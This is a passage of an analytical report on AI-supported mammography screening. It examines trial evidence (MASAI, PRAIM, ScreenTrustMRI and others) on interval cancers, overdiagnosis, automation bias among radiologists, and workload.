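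There is another reason to be cautious about the result for aggressive cancers. Luminal A tumours tend to have the best outlook, and the Norwegian records suggest that AI should find them more easily than other interval cancers. In MASAI, however, the AI group had 16 fewer interval cancers of the other invasive types and no fewer luminal A cancers. Subtracting the other types from all invasive interval cancers leaves 32 luminal A cancers in the AI group and 30 in the control group. AI-supported reading may have caught dangerous tumours that standard double reading would have missed, but the difference of 16 could also be due to chance.

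A modest fall in these cancers remains plausible. Predictions based on the Swedish records put the fall at about 5% to 11% at thresholds that gave close to real recall rates, and MASAI's estimate of 12% is close to that range. But the Swedish predictions assumed that every visible cancer the AI marked correctly would be found, so they are better read as upper limits.

### Why sensitivity rose

In MASAI, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers, so it can rise because radiologists find more at screening or because fewer appear afterwards. The higher sensitivity therefore does not prove that fewer cancers were missed.

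The calculation below, which is not from the trial's paper, changes one number at a time. The two groups were almost the same size, so their counts are directly comparable.

| | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | 262 | 93 | 73.8% |
| Only the interval cancers change | 262 | 82 | 76.2% |
| Only the cancers found at screening change | 338 | 93 | 78.4% |
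| AI-supported reading | 338 | 82 | 80.5% |

The 76 additional cancers found at screening would alone have raised sensitivity by 4.6 percentage points, and the drop of 11 interval cancers would alone have raised it by 2.4 points. About two-thirds of the rise therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening.

Sensitivity would have risen even if all 76 extra cancers had been harmless, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success. The AI group also had 65 more cancers in total, which raises the question of overdiagnosis. The rise in sensitivity is good evidence that AI-supported reading detects more cancers, which the detection rate had already shown. It adds little evidence that women had fewer cancers between screenings.

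The rise was similar across ages and levels of breast density but did not occur in in-situ cancers such as DCIS. In extremely dense breasts, where mammography works worst, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). That would be an important gain if it held up, but few women have breasts this dense, so the estimate must be based on a small number of cancers.

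### How many women a firm answer would take

Interval cancers are rare, so even a trial of MASAI's size has few of them to compare. A standard formula gives the number of women needed in each group to detect a difference between two rates:

women per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With MASAI's rates of 0.00176 and 0.00155, a trial would need roughly 590,000 women per group, or nearly 1.2 million in all. This is also an original calculation, and it assumes the true fall is the same as the observed one, about 12%.

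With 53,000 women per group, MASAI had only about a 13% chance of confirming a fall of that size, by the same formula. For an 80% chance, the true fall would have had to be about 37%, and even the most optimistic Swedish prediction was 19.3%. The trial was therefore never likely to show a clear reduction, and its failure to do so is only weak evidence against AI.

England's EDITH trial, which aims to include 660,000 women, should give a more precise estimate. English women wait three years between screenings, so more of them develop interval cancers, about 2.9 per 1,000 in Kelly and colleagues' sample. If EDITH divides its women equally among its three ways of reading, each group would have 220,000 women, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in interval cancers of about 15%. The real chance would be somewhat lower, because EDITH randomises whole clinic days rather than individual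 women. Pooling the interval cancers from several trials could narrow the estimate further if the trials used AI in similar ways.

### Sending high-risk women for MRI

All the strategies described so far send a suspicious mammogram back to radiologists, who look at the same images again. If dense tissue hides a tumour, they may not see it, however accurate the AI score is. ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial in Stockholm, used the score to choose women for MRI, which finds many tumours that mammography cannot show but is too expensive and scarce to offer to everyone.

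The trial's software, AISmartDensity, is used for a different purpose from the reading software in MASAI. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, it combines three models, which assess a woman's underlying risk of cancer, how likely her breast tissue is to hide a tumour, and any suspicious signs in the images. A high score doesn't have to be tied to a particular place in the breast, because the MRI examines both breasts.

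*AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) reports that the software scored 59,810 women with normal mammograms and classed 4,555 (7.6%) as high risk. Of these, 1,315 joined the randomised part of the trial, in which one group was offered an MRI scan and the other continued with ordinary screening. Over 27 months, the researchers counted failures of early detection, which they defined as an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres, or cancer that had reached the lymph nodes.

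Among high-risk women, there were 26.1 failures per 1,000 without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it, so offering MRI prevented about one failure for every 47 women offered a scan. The rate was just under 3 per 1,000 among the women whom the software had classed as low risk, who were not part of the randomised comparison. Offering MRI therefore brought the high-risk women's rate close to that of the low-risk women.

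Interval cancers alone fell by 19.4 per 1,000. Hall compares this with a fall of 4.1 per 1,000 in DENSE, an earlier trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. The comparison suggests that the AI score is better than density alone for identifying women who need MRI, though the trials differed in other ways.

The true effect is probably smaller than this. If the two groups were about equal in size, the headline result comes from around 17 women with a failure in one group and 3 in the other. A fall of 19.4 per 1,000 among all the women classed as high risk would prevent about 1.5 interval cancers for every 1,000 women screened. In MASAI's control group, also in Sweden, the rate among all women was only 1.76 per 1,000. Nearly all future interval cancers would therefore have to occur in the 7.6% of women the software classed as high risk, which is hard to believe. Fewer than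 a third of the eligible women took part, and they may have had a higher risk than the rest.

But even a much smaller effect would exceed anything that AI-supported reading has shown for interval cancers. A high score was more useful in this trial because it led to an MRI, which could find cancers hidden on the mammogram. Finding more cancers does not guarantee better outcomes, however. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) describes a study in which MRI found more early-stage cancers than mammography did in high-risk women but did not reduce the rate of advanced cancers. The ScreenTrustMRI researchers say that they need longer follow-up to learn whether earlier detection lowers mortality, and that the cost still needs to be studied. AISmartDensity remains a research tool and is not approved for clinical use.

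## Overdiagnosis and the extra cancers that AI finds

In MASAI, radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening than radiologists without it, but their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, many of the remaining extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, when they were larger. Some might never have caused symptoms, in which case AI led to unnecessary treatment.

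### Why overdiagnosis is invisible in any one woman

Doctors treat nearly every breast cancer they diagnose, so they rarely see how one would have developed without treatment. If a woman is well ten years after surgery, her medical records cannot show whether the surgery saved her life or removed a tumour that would never have harmed her.

*Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes* (Vratanar and Pohar Perme, 2026) defines overdiagnosis in terms of lead time, the gap between a diagnosis at screening and the date when symptoms would have led to a diagnosis without screening. A cancer counts as overdiagnosed if its lead time is longer than the rest of the woman's life.

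According to *Overdetection of Breast Cancer*, a cancer is overdiagnosed if it would never progress, or would progress so slowly that the woman would die of something else first. Slow growth matters more in older women, who have fewer years left. esanum's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis in women over 70 very common* reports Yale estimates that 31% of the cancers found in screened women aged 70 to 74 were overdiagnosed, and 54% in those over 85.

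### Estimating it in groups

Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis by comparing the number of cancers diagnosed in women who attend screening and in women who do not. Screening brings diagnoses forward, so women who attend will have more diagnoses while screening continues, even if every cancer found is dangerous. After screening stops, they should have fewer new diagnoses than the others for a while, because doctors have already found the tumours that would have appeared then. If their total is still higher many years later, this suggests overdiagnosis.

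*Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* (Wang, Sultana and colleagues, 2023) used this method on 41,330 women in Western Australia. It estimated that 122 of every 1,000 women who started screening at 50 would be diagnosed with breast cancer by age 85, compared with 97 of every 1,000 who did not attend. The 25 additional cancers are 21% of those in the screened women (95% confidence interval 13% to 27%). At age 60 the figure was 28%, so stopping the comparison then would have made overdiagnosis look more common. The main weakness is that women chose whether to attend. Those who attended had a much lower death rate from other causes, so the groups probably differed in more than screening.

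The alternative is to model the lead time and calculate how many women would die of other causes before their cancer caused symptoms. Vratanar and Pohar Perme did this for Slovenia, which introduced screening region by region from 2008. The staggered rollout let them compare invited women with women the programme had not yet reached.

One model assumed that every cancer found at screening would eventually progress, and estimated an average lead time of 3.8 years. Few women die of other causes in so short a time, so this model implies little overdiagnosis. A second model allowed some cancers never to progress, and it fitted the data better. It estimated that 30% of screen-detected cancers were non-progressive and that total overdiagnosis was 33% (25% to 43%). A simple count of excess cancers in the same data gave 36%.

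Other estimates are much lower. Allegretto, in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*, describes a study of more than 57,000 women in the English programme that estimated overdiagnosis at 3.7% of screen-detected cancers. *Overdetection of Breast Cancer* cites an American model by Ryser and colleagues that gave 15%. Two-thirds of the overdiagnosed cancers in that model were progressing but would not have caused symptoms before the woman died, whereas nearly all of those in the Slovenian model were non-progressive.

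### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates of overdiagnosis differ partly because studies use different denominators. The 25 additional cancers in the Australian study are 21% of the cancers in screened women, 26% of the number expected without screening, and 2.5% of the women. The Slovenian and English figures are percentages of only the cancers found at screening, a smaller denominator that gives a larger percentage. Flemban (2023), in *Overdiagnosis Due to Screening Mammography for Breast Cancer*, lists the denominator, the length of follow-up and whether researchers include DCIS among the causes of variation. Leaving out DCIS cuts the Australian figure from 21% to 14%.

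Researchers also have to assume how common breast cancer would have been without screening. *Quality-adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening*, a Norwegian study, assumes that the rate would have stayed at its 1980 to 1985 level. If breast cancer has become more common for other reasons, this method wrongly counts some of the increase as overdiagnosis.

A British expert panel that reviewed the evidence estimated overdiagnosis at 11% to 19%, according to Bertolaccini and colleagues. Screening without AI probably causes some overdiagnosis, but nobody knows the amount precisely enough to use it as a baseline for measuring how much AI adds.

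### How accuracy scores reward harmless cancers

Every accuracy measure used so far counts a biopsy-confirmed cancer as a correct answer, whether or not it would ever have harmed the woman. The imaginary reader found 60 of 80 cancers among 10,000 women and raised 794 false alarms. If an AI system helped this reader find ten more cancers, all of them harmless, these measures would count all ten as correct answers.

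| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6 | 7 |
| PPV of recall | 7.0% | 8.1% |
| Sensitivity | 75% (60 of 80) | 78% (70 of 90) |

All three measures improve, but no woman is better off and ten are treated unnecessarily. The total number of cancers rises to 90 because AI finds harmless ones that would otherwise have gone undetected.

Test sets have the same flaw, because they include harmless cancers that doctors once diagnosed, and a system would score lower for ignoring them. Developers also train the software on such diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues explain that the labels for the AI in PRAIM came from radiology reports, marked-up images and biopsies. None of these shows how a cancer would have developed without treatment. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* that AI could help to minimise overdiagnosis.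 That seems unlikely for software trained this way, because nobody can label the harmless cancers for it to learn from.

### The types of cancer found in MASAI

Nobody can tell which individual cancers are harmless, but some types are more likely to be harmless than others. Low-grade tumours, whose cells look less abnormal, tend to grow slowly. Hernström and colleagues reported the type and grade of the cancers found at screening in MASAI.

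| Found at screening | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading | Ratio of rates (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All invasive | 270 | 217 | 1.24 (1.04 to 1.48) |
| Invasive, grade 1 (lowest) | 100 | 67 | 1.49 (1.09 to 2.03) |
| Invasive, grade 2 | 128 | 118 | 1.08 (0.84 to 1.39) |
| Invasive, grade 3 | 35 | 29 | 1.20 (0.74 to 1.97) |
| All in situ | 68 | 45 | 1.51 (1.03 to 2.19) |
| DCIS, low grade | 3 | 3 | |
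| DCIS, intermediate grade | 29 | 20 | 1.45 (0.82 to 2.55) |
| DCIS, high grade | 32 | 20 | 1.59 (0.91 to 2.79) |

Hernström and colleagues conclude that AI helps detect clinically relevant cancer early. Most of the additional cancers were invasive, small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Radiologists found 16 triple-negative cancers with AI and six without it. Detection of low-grade DCIS, which Hernström and colleagues consider a likely source of overdiagnosis, did not increase. Of the 21 additional cases of DCIS, 12 were high grade, which often becomes invasive. The researchers accept that the other nine, all of intermediate grade, could add to overdiagnosis. Bertolaccini and colleagues also interpret the results as a sign of genuine benefit.

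The evidence that AI does not increase detection of low-grade DCIS is weak, because it rests on three cases in each group. By a standard approximation, those counts are compatible with anything from a fivefold fall to a fivefold rise. Low-grade invasive cancers did increase, accounting for 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers. These tumours can spread and kill, but some grow so slowly that they might never have caused symptoms. The women's age is a reason to expect less overdiagnosis, since half were under 54, so most of their tumours would have had decades to progress.

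A more sensitive reader could also find some of the many in situ cancers that now go undiagnosed. *Prevalence of incidental breast cancer and precursor lesions in autopsy studies* estimates that about 9% of women have an undiagnosed in situ cancer, while doctors diagnose one in only about 2% of women over a lifetime. Most of these lesions are evidently never diagnosed, though many may be too small to show on a mammogram.

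### Why PRAIM found more DCIS

PRAIM, the German study in which radiologists chose when to use AI, gives a less reassuring picture.

| Change in detection with AI (95% CI) | MASAI | PRAIM, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| DCIS | +48% (1% to 118%) | +67.6% (29.6% to 116.8%) |
| All invasive | +24% (4% to 48%) | +7.8% (−4.3% to 21.3%) |
| Invasive, grade 1 | +49% (9% to 103%) | +30.0% (0.7% to 67.9%) |
| Invasive, grade 3 | +20% (−26% to 97%) | −28.7% (−48.4% to −1.4%) |

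In MASAI, about 70% of the additional cancers were invasive. In PRAIM, screening with AI found about one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these additional cancers were DCIS. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that this raises concerns about overdiagnosis, though some of the DCIS might otherwise have become invasive. They did not report its grade, so it is unclear whether the increase was in low-grade DCIS.

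AI does not change which tumours are present on the day of screening, so if the fall in grade 3 cancers is real, radiologists using AI missed some of these cancers. The fall could also be due to chance or to differences between the groups. The grade was missing or undetermined for 8.7% of invasive cancers in the AI group and 4.6% in the control group, which could explain part of the fall. Radiologists may also have used their usual software for the most obviously suspicious mammograms, which would put more aggressive tumours in the control group despite the statistical adjustment.

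The cancers found after a safety-net alert provide a check that does not depend on comparing the two groups. Of these 204 cancers, 61 (30%) were DCIS, the same as the share of in situ cancers among MASAI's additional detections. Those 61 cases amount to 0.23 per 1,000 women in the AI group, well below the 0.6 from the adjusted comparison. Some of the gap could be a real effect of AI, if radiologists looked harder at mammograms without a "normal" tag. But before adjustment, the DCIS rate was only 30% higher in the AI group, so the estimate of 67.6% depends heavily on the adjustment and may be too high.

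Chance may explain much of the remaining difference between the studies. If AI had the same effect on the detection of invasive cancers in both, a gap at least as large as the one between 24% and 7.8% would occur about one time in five, according to a calculation made for this report from the published confidence intervals. The mix of cancers also changed within MASAI. Among the first 80,000 women, about half of the additional cancers were invasive and half were in situ. The invasive share later grew, and Hernström and colleagues suggest this was because radiologists became more used to the AI.

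AI could plausibly increase DCIS diagnoses because it responds strongly to calcifications, a common sign of DCIS. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI) on screening mammograms*, reviewed 120 Norwegian mammograms that two AI models had scored in the top 5%, from women who were not diagnosed with cancer in the next six years. The models had marked calcifications alone in 72% and 68% of these mammograms, compared with 25% of 120 high-scoring mammograms with a confirmed cancer. If the high scores had led to biopsies, pathologists might have found DCIS in some of the women who went six years without a cancer diagnosis.

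### Adding up the cancers in MASAI

The table below is an original calculation. It adds the interval cancers reported by Gommers and colleagues to the cancers found at screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Luminal A (usually slow-growing)** | 198 | 167 | +31 |
| At screening | 166 | 137 | +29 |
| Interval | 32 | 30 | +2 |
| **Other invasive types** | 141 | 136 | +5 |
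| At screening | 98 | 77 | +21 |
| Interval | 43 | 59 | −16 |
| **In situ** | 75 | 49 | +26 |
| At screening | 68 | 45 | +23 |
| Interval | 7 | 4 | +3 |
| **All cancers, including unclassified** | 420 | 355 | +65 |

Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. The ratio of the rates is 1.18 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.36). The extra diagnoses must come from cancers that would otherwise have appeared more than two years later, from overdiagnosis, or from chance.

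Radiologists with AI found 21 more cancers of the more aggressive invasive types at screening, and 16 fewer appeared afterwards, as one would expect if AI brought their diagnosis forward. Luminal A and in situ cancers account for 57 of the 65 extra diagnoses, with no matching fall in interval cancers. These extra cancers might otherwise have appeared years later, or never. The numbers are small, so this difference between cancer types is only suggestive.

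Interval cancers can fall only slightly even without overdiagnosis, because many of the cancers that AI can find early would otherwise be found at the next screening. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes a study that ran AI on mammograms radiologists had cleared. The 5% with the highest scores included 53 later interval cancers and 121 cancers found at the next screening. If MASAI's 76 additional cancers had split in that proportion, about 23 of them would have been interval cancers. The actual fall was 11, with a confidence interval from about 37 fewer to 15 more. That range includes a fall of 23, so MASAI's result is compatible with no added overdiagnosis.

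If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer women should have large tumours. In the AI group, 82 women had a tumour larger than 20 millimetres, compared with 96 in the control group, counting both cancers found at screening and interval cancers. The difference is encouraging, but chance could easily explain it.

### What economic models assume

Anyone modelling the cost of AI-supported screening has to make an assumption about these extra cancers. Lyth and colleagues assumed that AI does not change the total number of cancers diagnosed, so each extra cancer found at screening means one fewer interval cancer. In their model, interval cancers fall by about half, compared with the 12% reduction estimated in MASAI.

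The model predicts savings of about €59,000 per 1,000 women over their lifetimes. Screening costs slightly more with AI, so the entire saving comes from treating cancers at an earlier stage. If some of the extra cancers were harmless, the health service would pay to treat women who needed no treatment, and the saving would shrink or disappear.

*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast screening programme* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) predicts that replacing one of two readers with AI would reduce costs and deaths. It assumes that overdiagnosis is as common among cancers found with AI as among other screen-detected cancers, but warns that AI may pick out harmless lesions and calls for research on whether AI changes the rate of overdiagnosis.

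### What later screening rounds could show

Each explanation for MASAI's 65 additional cancers predicts something different about later years.

| Explanation | Total cancers in the two groups | Large and advanced cancers | Other trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier detection | Converge, as the AI group has fewer cancers later | Fewer in the AI group | Similar convergence |
| Overdiagnosis | Stay apart | No fall | A lasting excess, mostly low-grade and in situ |
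| Chance | Stay apart | No consistent difference | No consistent excess |

The comparison would be clearest if radiologists read both groups' next mammograms without AI. If they used AI for both groups, they might find harmless cancers in the control group like those already found and treated in the AI group, and the groups' cancer totals would converge even if AI caused overdiagnosis. If only the original AI group continued with AI, earlier detection would keep its total higher until screening stopped, even without overdiagnosis. Many Swedish regions are already adopting AI, so a comparison without it may be hard to arrange.

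One more round of screening might not be enough to show whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. Suppose that standard reading again finds about 260 cancers in the control group. If all 65 extra cancers would otherwise have been found in that round, the AI group would have about 195, a difference too large to be explained by chance. If only half would have been found then, the difference would be about 32, which could easily be due to chance.

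No second-round results from MASAI had appeared by early December 2026. A review from October, *Augmentation or erosion?*, lists three planned analyses from the trial, and all cover a single screening per woman. Destounis, a radiologist quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, called the study important but noted the lack of long-term data on interval cancers and on types of cancer found in later rounds. Hernström and colleagues agree that only long-term follow-up can confirm a fall in advanced cancers.

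AuntMinnie's *Cochrane group again takes aim at breast screening* (2017) reports a study of ordinary screening in Denmark, led by Karsten Juhl Jørgensen, from a group that has long criticised breast screening. After 17 years of organised screening, the study found many more early tumours and cases of DCIS but no measurable fall in advanced tumours.

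## How radiologists' work and judgement change with AI

In nearly all the trials, people made the final decision on whether to recall a woman, so the AI's accuracy could affect the outcome only through how radiologists responded to its scores and marks. Radiologists can accept a wrong suggestion or dismiss a correct one, and there is evidence of both in breast imaging.

### Why two accuracies do not give a third

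Suppose again that 80 of 10,000 screened women have cancer, and that a radiologist and an AI system would each find 60 of them working alone. The number they find together depends on whether they miss the same cancers and on what the radiologist does when their readings differ.

| Radiologist's rule | They never miss the same cancer | Their misses are unrelated | They miss the same 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
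| Recall if either is suspicious | 80 | 75 | 60 |
| Ignore the AI | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Recall only if both are suspicious | 40 | 45 | 60 |

The total ranges from 40 to 80, although each has a sensitivity of 75% throughout. Real radiologists follow none of these rules consistently, so their joint sensitivity has to be written in terms of their behaviour:

joint sensitivity = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here, s is the AI's sensitivity, a is the share of AI-flagged cancers that the radiologist recalls, and b is the share of unflagged cancers that the radiologist recalls. A test of the software alone measures only s. Researchers can measure a and b only by observing radiologists who can see the AI's output, and both may change with the display, the threshold and the radiologist. The same breakdown applies to false alarms.

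In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists double-read and discussed a set of old Swedish mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, then did so again with AI after a six-week break. With AI, their sensitivity fell from 84% to 78%, while their specificity rose from 67% to 85%. They seem to have used the software more to rule cancer out than to find it.

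### Following wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in mammography. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard American scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

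| Experience | Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, gave the wrong grade more often than not when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic would tend to cause false alarms.

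These percentages overstate what would happen in screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the radiologists' decisions did not affect any patients. The table also compares correct suggestions with incorrect ones, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions raising accuracy. A wrong grade does not always mean a wrong recall decision, since some neighbouring grades lead to the same action.

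Bad advice from humans may cause the same problem. The same review describes an experiment in which physicians received identical bad advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases.

Another 2023 study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, found a similar pattern over 15 mammography tasks. Radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and wrong 72% of the time when it was incorrect. Some could also view explanations of the suggestion, including a heatmap of the suspicious areas. They often looked at the heatmap, frequently before the suggestion, but the explanations did not clearly reduce their errors. Experience made no significant difference either.

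### When the software marks nothing

Most mammography software marks suspicious areas and does not suggest a grade, so its most dangerous error is to leave a cancer unmarked. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested how the software's errors affect readers. Ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience interpreted 60 cases without AI, and the same cases with Lunit's software six weeks later, while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy women for whom it raised a false alarm.

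On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to between five and six. Their eyes paused slightly less often on these images, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. Taib told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the readers had searched less when the software failed to highlight the right area. Taplin and colleagues had reported a similar effect with the older CAD programs.

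The results for the false alarms are harder to explain by automation bias. If the readers had trusted the marks too much, they should have recalled more of these healthy women, but they recalled fewer, and their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The fall in sensitivity and the rise in specificity would both occur if the readers had become less willing to recall anyone in the second round. The radiologists in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study also recalled fewer women when they used AI, which was again only in the second round. Some of the lost sensitivity may therefore come from the order of the readings. An experiment that randomized the order could separate this effect from automation bias.

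In another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, which the researchers describe as a more efficient search. Reading time was almost unchanged, at 30.8 seconds with AI and 29.4 without, according to *Sharper Screening*. The two eye-tracking studies are compatible, because looking mainly where the software points saves effort when the mark is in the right place but makes it easier to overlook a cancer elsewhere.

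The effect of this on screening depends on how often the software misses a cancer. If it flags 90% of the 80 cancers in 10,000 women, it misses eight. If the readers' sensitivity on those eight fell from 71% to 39%, they would miss between two and three more cancers. The software would make up for this if it helped them find three more of the other 72. The results of MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial, already include any such losses, and radiologists with AI still found 29% more cancers. Automation bias can therefore reduce the benefit of AI without cancelling it, though a programme with weaker software or a badly set threshold would lose more of that benefit.

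Dratsch suggests showing radiologists the software's confidence level, teaching them how it reaches its results, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. There is little evidence that training works. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Those who received faulty advice from a chatbot still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The course may have reduced this effect, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

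PRAIM used a different safeguard, withholding its alert until the radiologist had judged the mammogram, which keeps a wrong alert from shaping the first impression. This does not help when the software tags a cancer as normal, because radiologists could see that tag in the worklist before they opened the images. They did not always accept the tag, and sent 8,032 examinations tagged as normal to a consensus meeting, which recalled 1,905 of the women. Only 20 of those recalled, about 1%, had cancer, and the other recalls were false alarms.

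### Dismissing correct flags

Radiologists were sceptical of the AI in the live clinics of ScreenTrustCAD, the paired trial in Stockholm. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* summarises a later analysis that compared what happened to women according to which readers, human or AI, had flagged them. The last column here is calculated from the other two.

| Flagged by | Recalled after discussion | Recalled women with cancer | Cancers per 100 women flagged |
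|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.2 |

Women were recalled after the discussions three times as often when one radiologist had raised the concern as when only the AI had. Yet women flagged only by the AI were twice as likely to be found to have cancer. When two radiologists raised a concern and the AI did not, more than half of the women were recalled, and only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer. Karin Dembrower, who led the trial, says in Capio S:t Göran's *10 gånger fler cancerfall hittas när AI har flaggat en mammografiundersökning* that radiologists tend to agree with each other because they see the same things.

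That page's headline translates as "10 times more cancer cases found when AI has flagged a mammogram". It refers to the share of recalled women who had cancer, and the number of cancers found did not rise tenfold.

The comparison suggests that radiologists at the meetings required stronger evidence to recall a woman when the AI had flagged her than when a colleague had. The women they recalled on the AI's advice were presumably those with the clearest signs, so the comparison doesn't prove that they dismissed many cancers.

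In Warren and colleagues' study, arbitration removed most of the early detection that the AI had seemed to offer. Working in pairs, 22 London readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from past screenings, and long follow-up made it possible to count the cancers they dismissed. The first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers before arbitration, but only 8.8% were still marked for recall afterwards. For cancers found at the next screening, the share fell from 34.0% to 8.1%. The fall was much smaller for cancers originally found at screening, from 99.1% to 92.3%.

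In 93 women with cancer, the pair overruled a correct recall by the AI. Thirteen of these cancers had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screening. Several features of the cases make the readers' decisions understandable:

- In 36 of the 84 women for whom the cancer's location was known, the AI had marked the wrong place. In another 20 it had marked the cancer but also other areas.
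- About 75% of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all the women in the AI arm who went to arbitration. The readers could see whether an area had changed, but the AI did not analyse earlier images.
- The software displayed boxes around suspicious areas without a score, so a reader could not tell a strong suspicion from a weak one.

Of the 8,732 arbitrations, 8,148 concerned women without cancer, and the readers correctly overruled about 74% of the AI's false alarms. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the tool, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve considered it unreliable for calcifications, and 12 considered it unreliable for women with earlier images.

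This scepticism can be useful. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, after either an AI system or another radiologist had read the mammograms. The odds that they would overturn a wrong first opinion were about twice as high if it came from the AI, but this did not fully make up for the AI's lower specificity. When the results were weighted to a realistic share of cancers, the recall rate was 20.8% when the AI read first and 16.8% when a radiologist did.

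Radiologists followed bad advice in the experiments of Dratsch and colleagues but rejected good advice in Stockholm and London, where the conditions were very different. Dratsch's radiologists saw the AI's suggestion while forming their own opinion, and ten correct suggestions had given them reason to trust it. In Stockholm, the reviewers often knew that two colleagues had already cleared the woman, and in London they had seen many false alarms. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who used AI to detect bleeding in the brain, half trusted the software when it agreed with them and only 3% when it did not. AI may therefore influence radiologists most before they have made up their minds. The team that ran the 2025 eye-tracking study is testing whether to show the AI's output immediately or only on request,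 according to RSNA.

### Four meanings of workload

Claims that AI reduces radiologists' workload usually refer to the number of first and second readings. Arbitration, total working time and the workload of recall clinics can change by different amounts or in the opposite direction. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with Google's system at five English screening services.

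| | Two readers | One reader plus AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings before arbitration | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4% |
| Arbitration readings | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3% |
| Total reader time, in equivalent readings | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1% |

Readings did not fall by the full 50% because the software could not process some mammograms, which still needed two people. In the last row, one arbitration counts as five ordinary readings, based on times of 132 seconds for an arbitration and 25 seconds for a reading. With the same counts, the saving would be 21% if an arbitration took as long as ten readings and 40% if it took as long as two.

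The increase in arbitration also depends on a service's existing rules. Warren and colleagues studied two services. One sent only disagreements to arbitration, and replacing its second reader with AI raised arbitrations by 142%. The other already arbitrated every suspicious mammogram, so arbitrations rose by only 22%. Warren and colleagues report that AI saved 36% and 44% of reading time, but applying the same five-to-one assumption to their published counts gives about 33% and 34%.

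AI can save staff time overall and still leave the scarcest staff busier. Some English services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitration. In those services, AI could take over readings that radiographers do while giving senior readers 60% more arbitration.

Kelly and colleagues did not measure the effect on recall clinics, where extra work could cancel out the time saved on reading. At 25 seconds a reading, their simulated strategy would save roughly five hours of reader time per 1,000 women screened. If each recalled woman took half an hour of a radiologist's time, ten extra recalls per 1,000 would use up that saving. In the Córdoba trial, the AI strategy raised recalls by 13 per 1,000 among women who had ordinary mammography, though it also saved more reading time than Kelly and colleagues' strategy.

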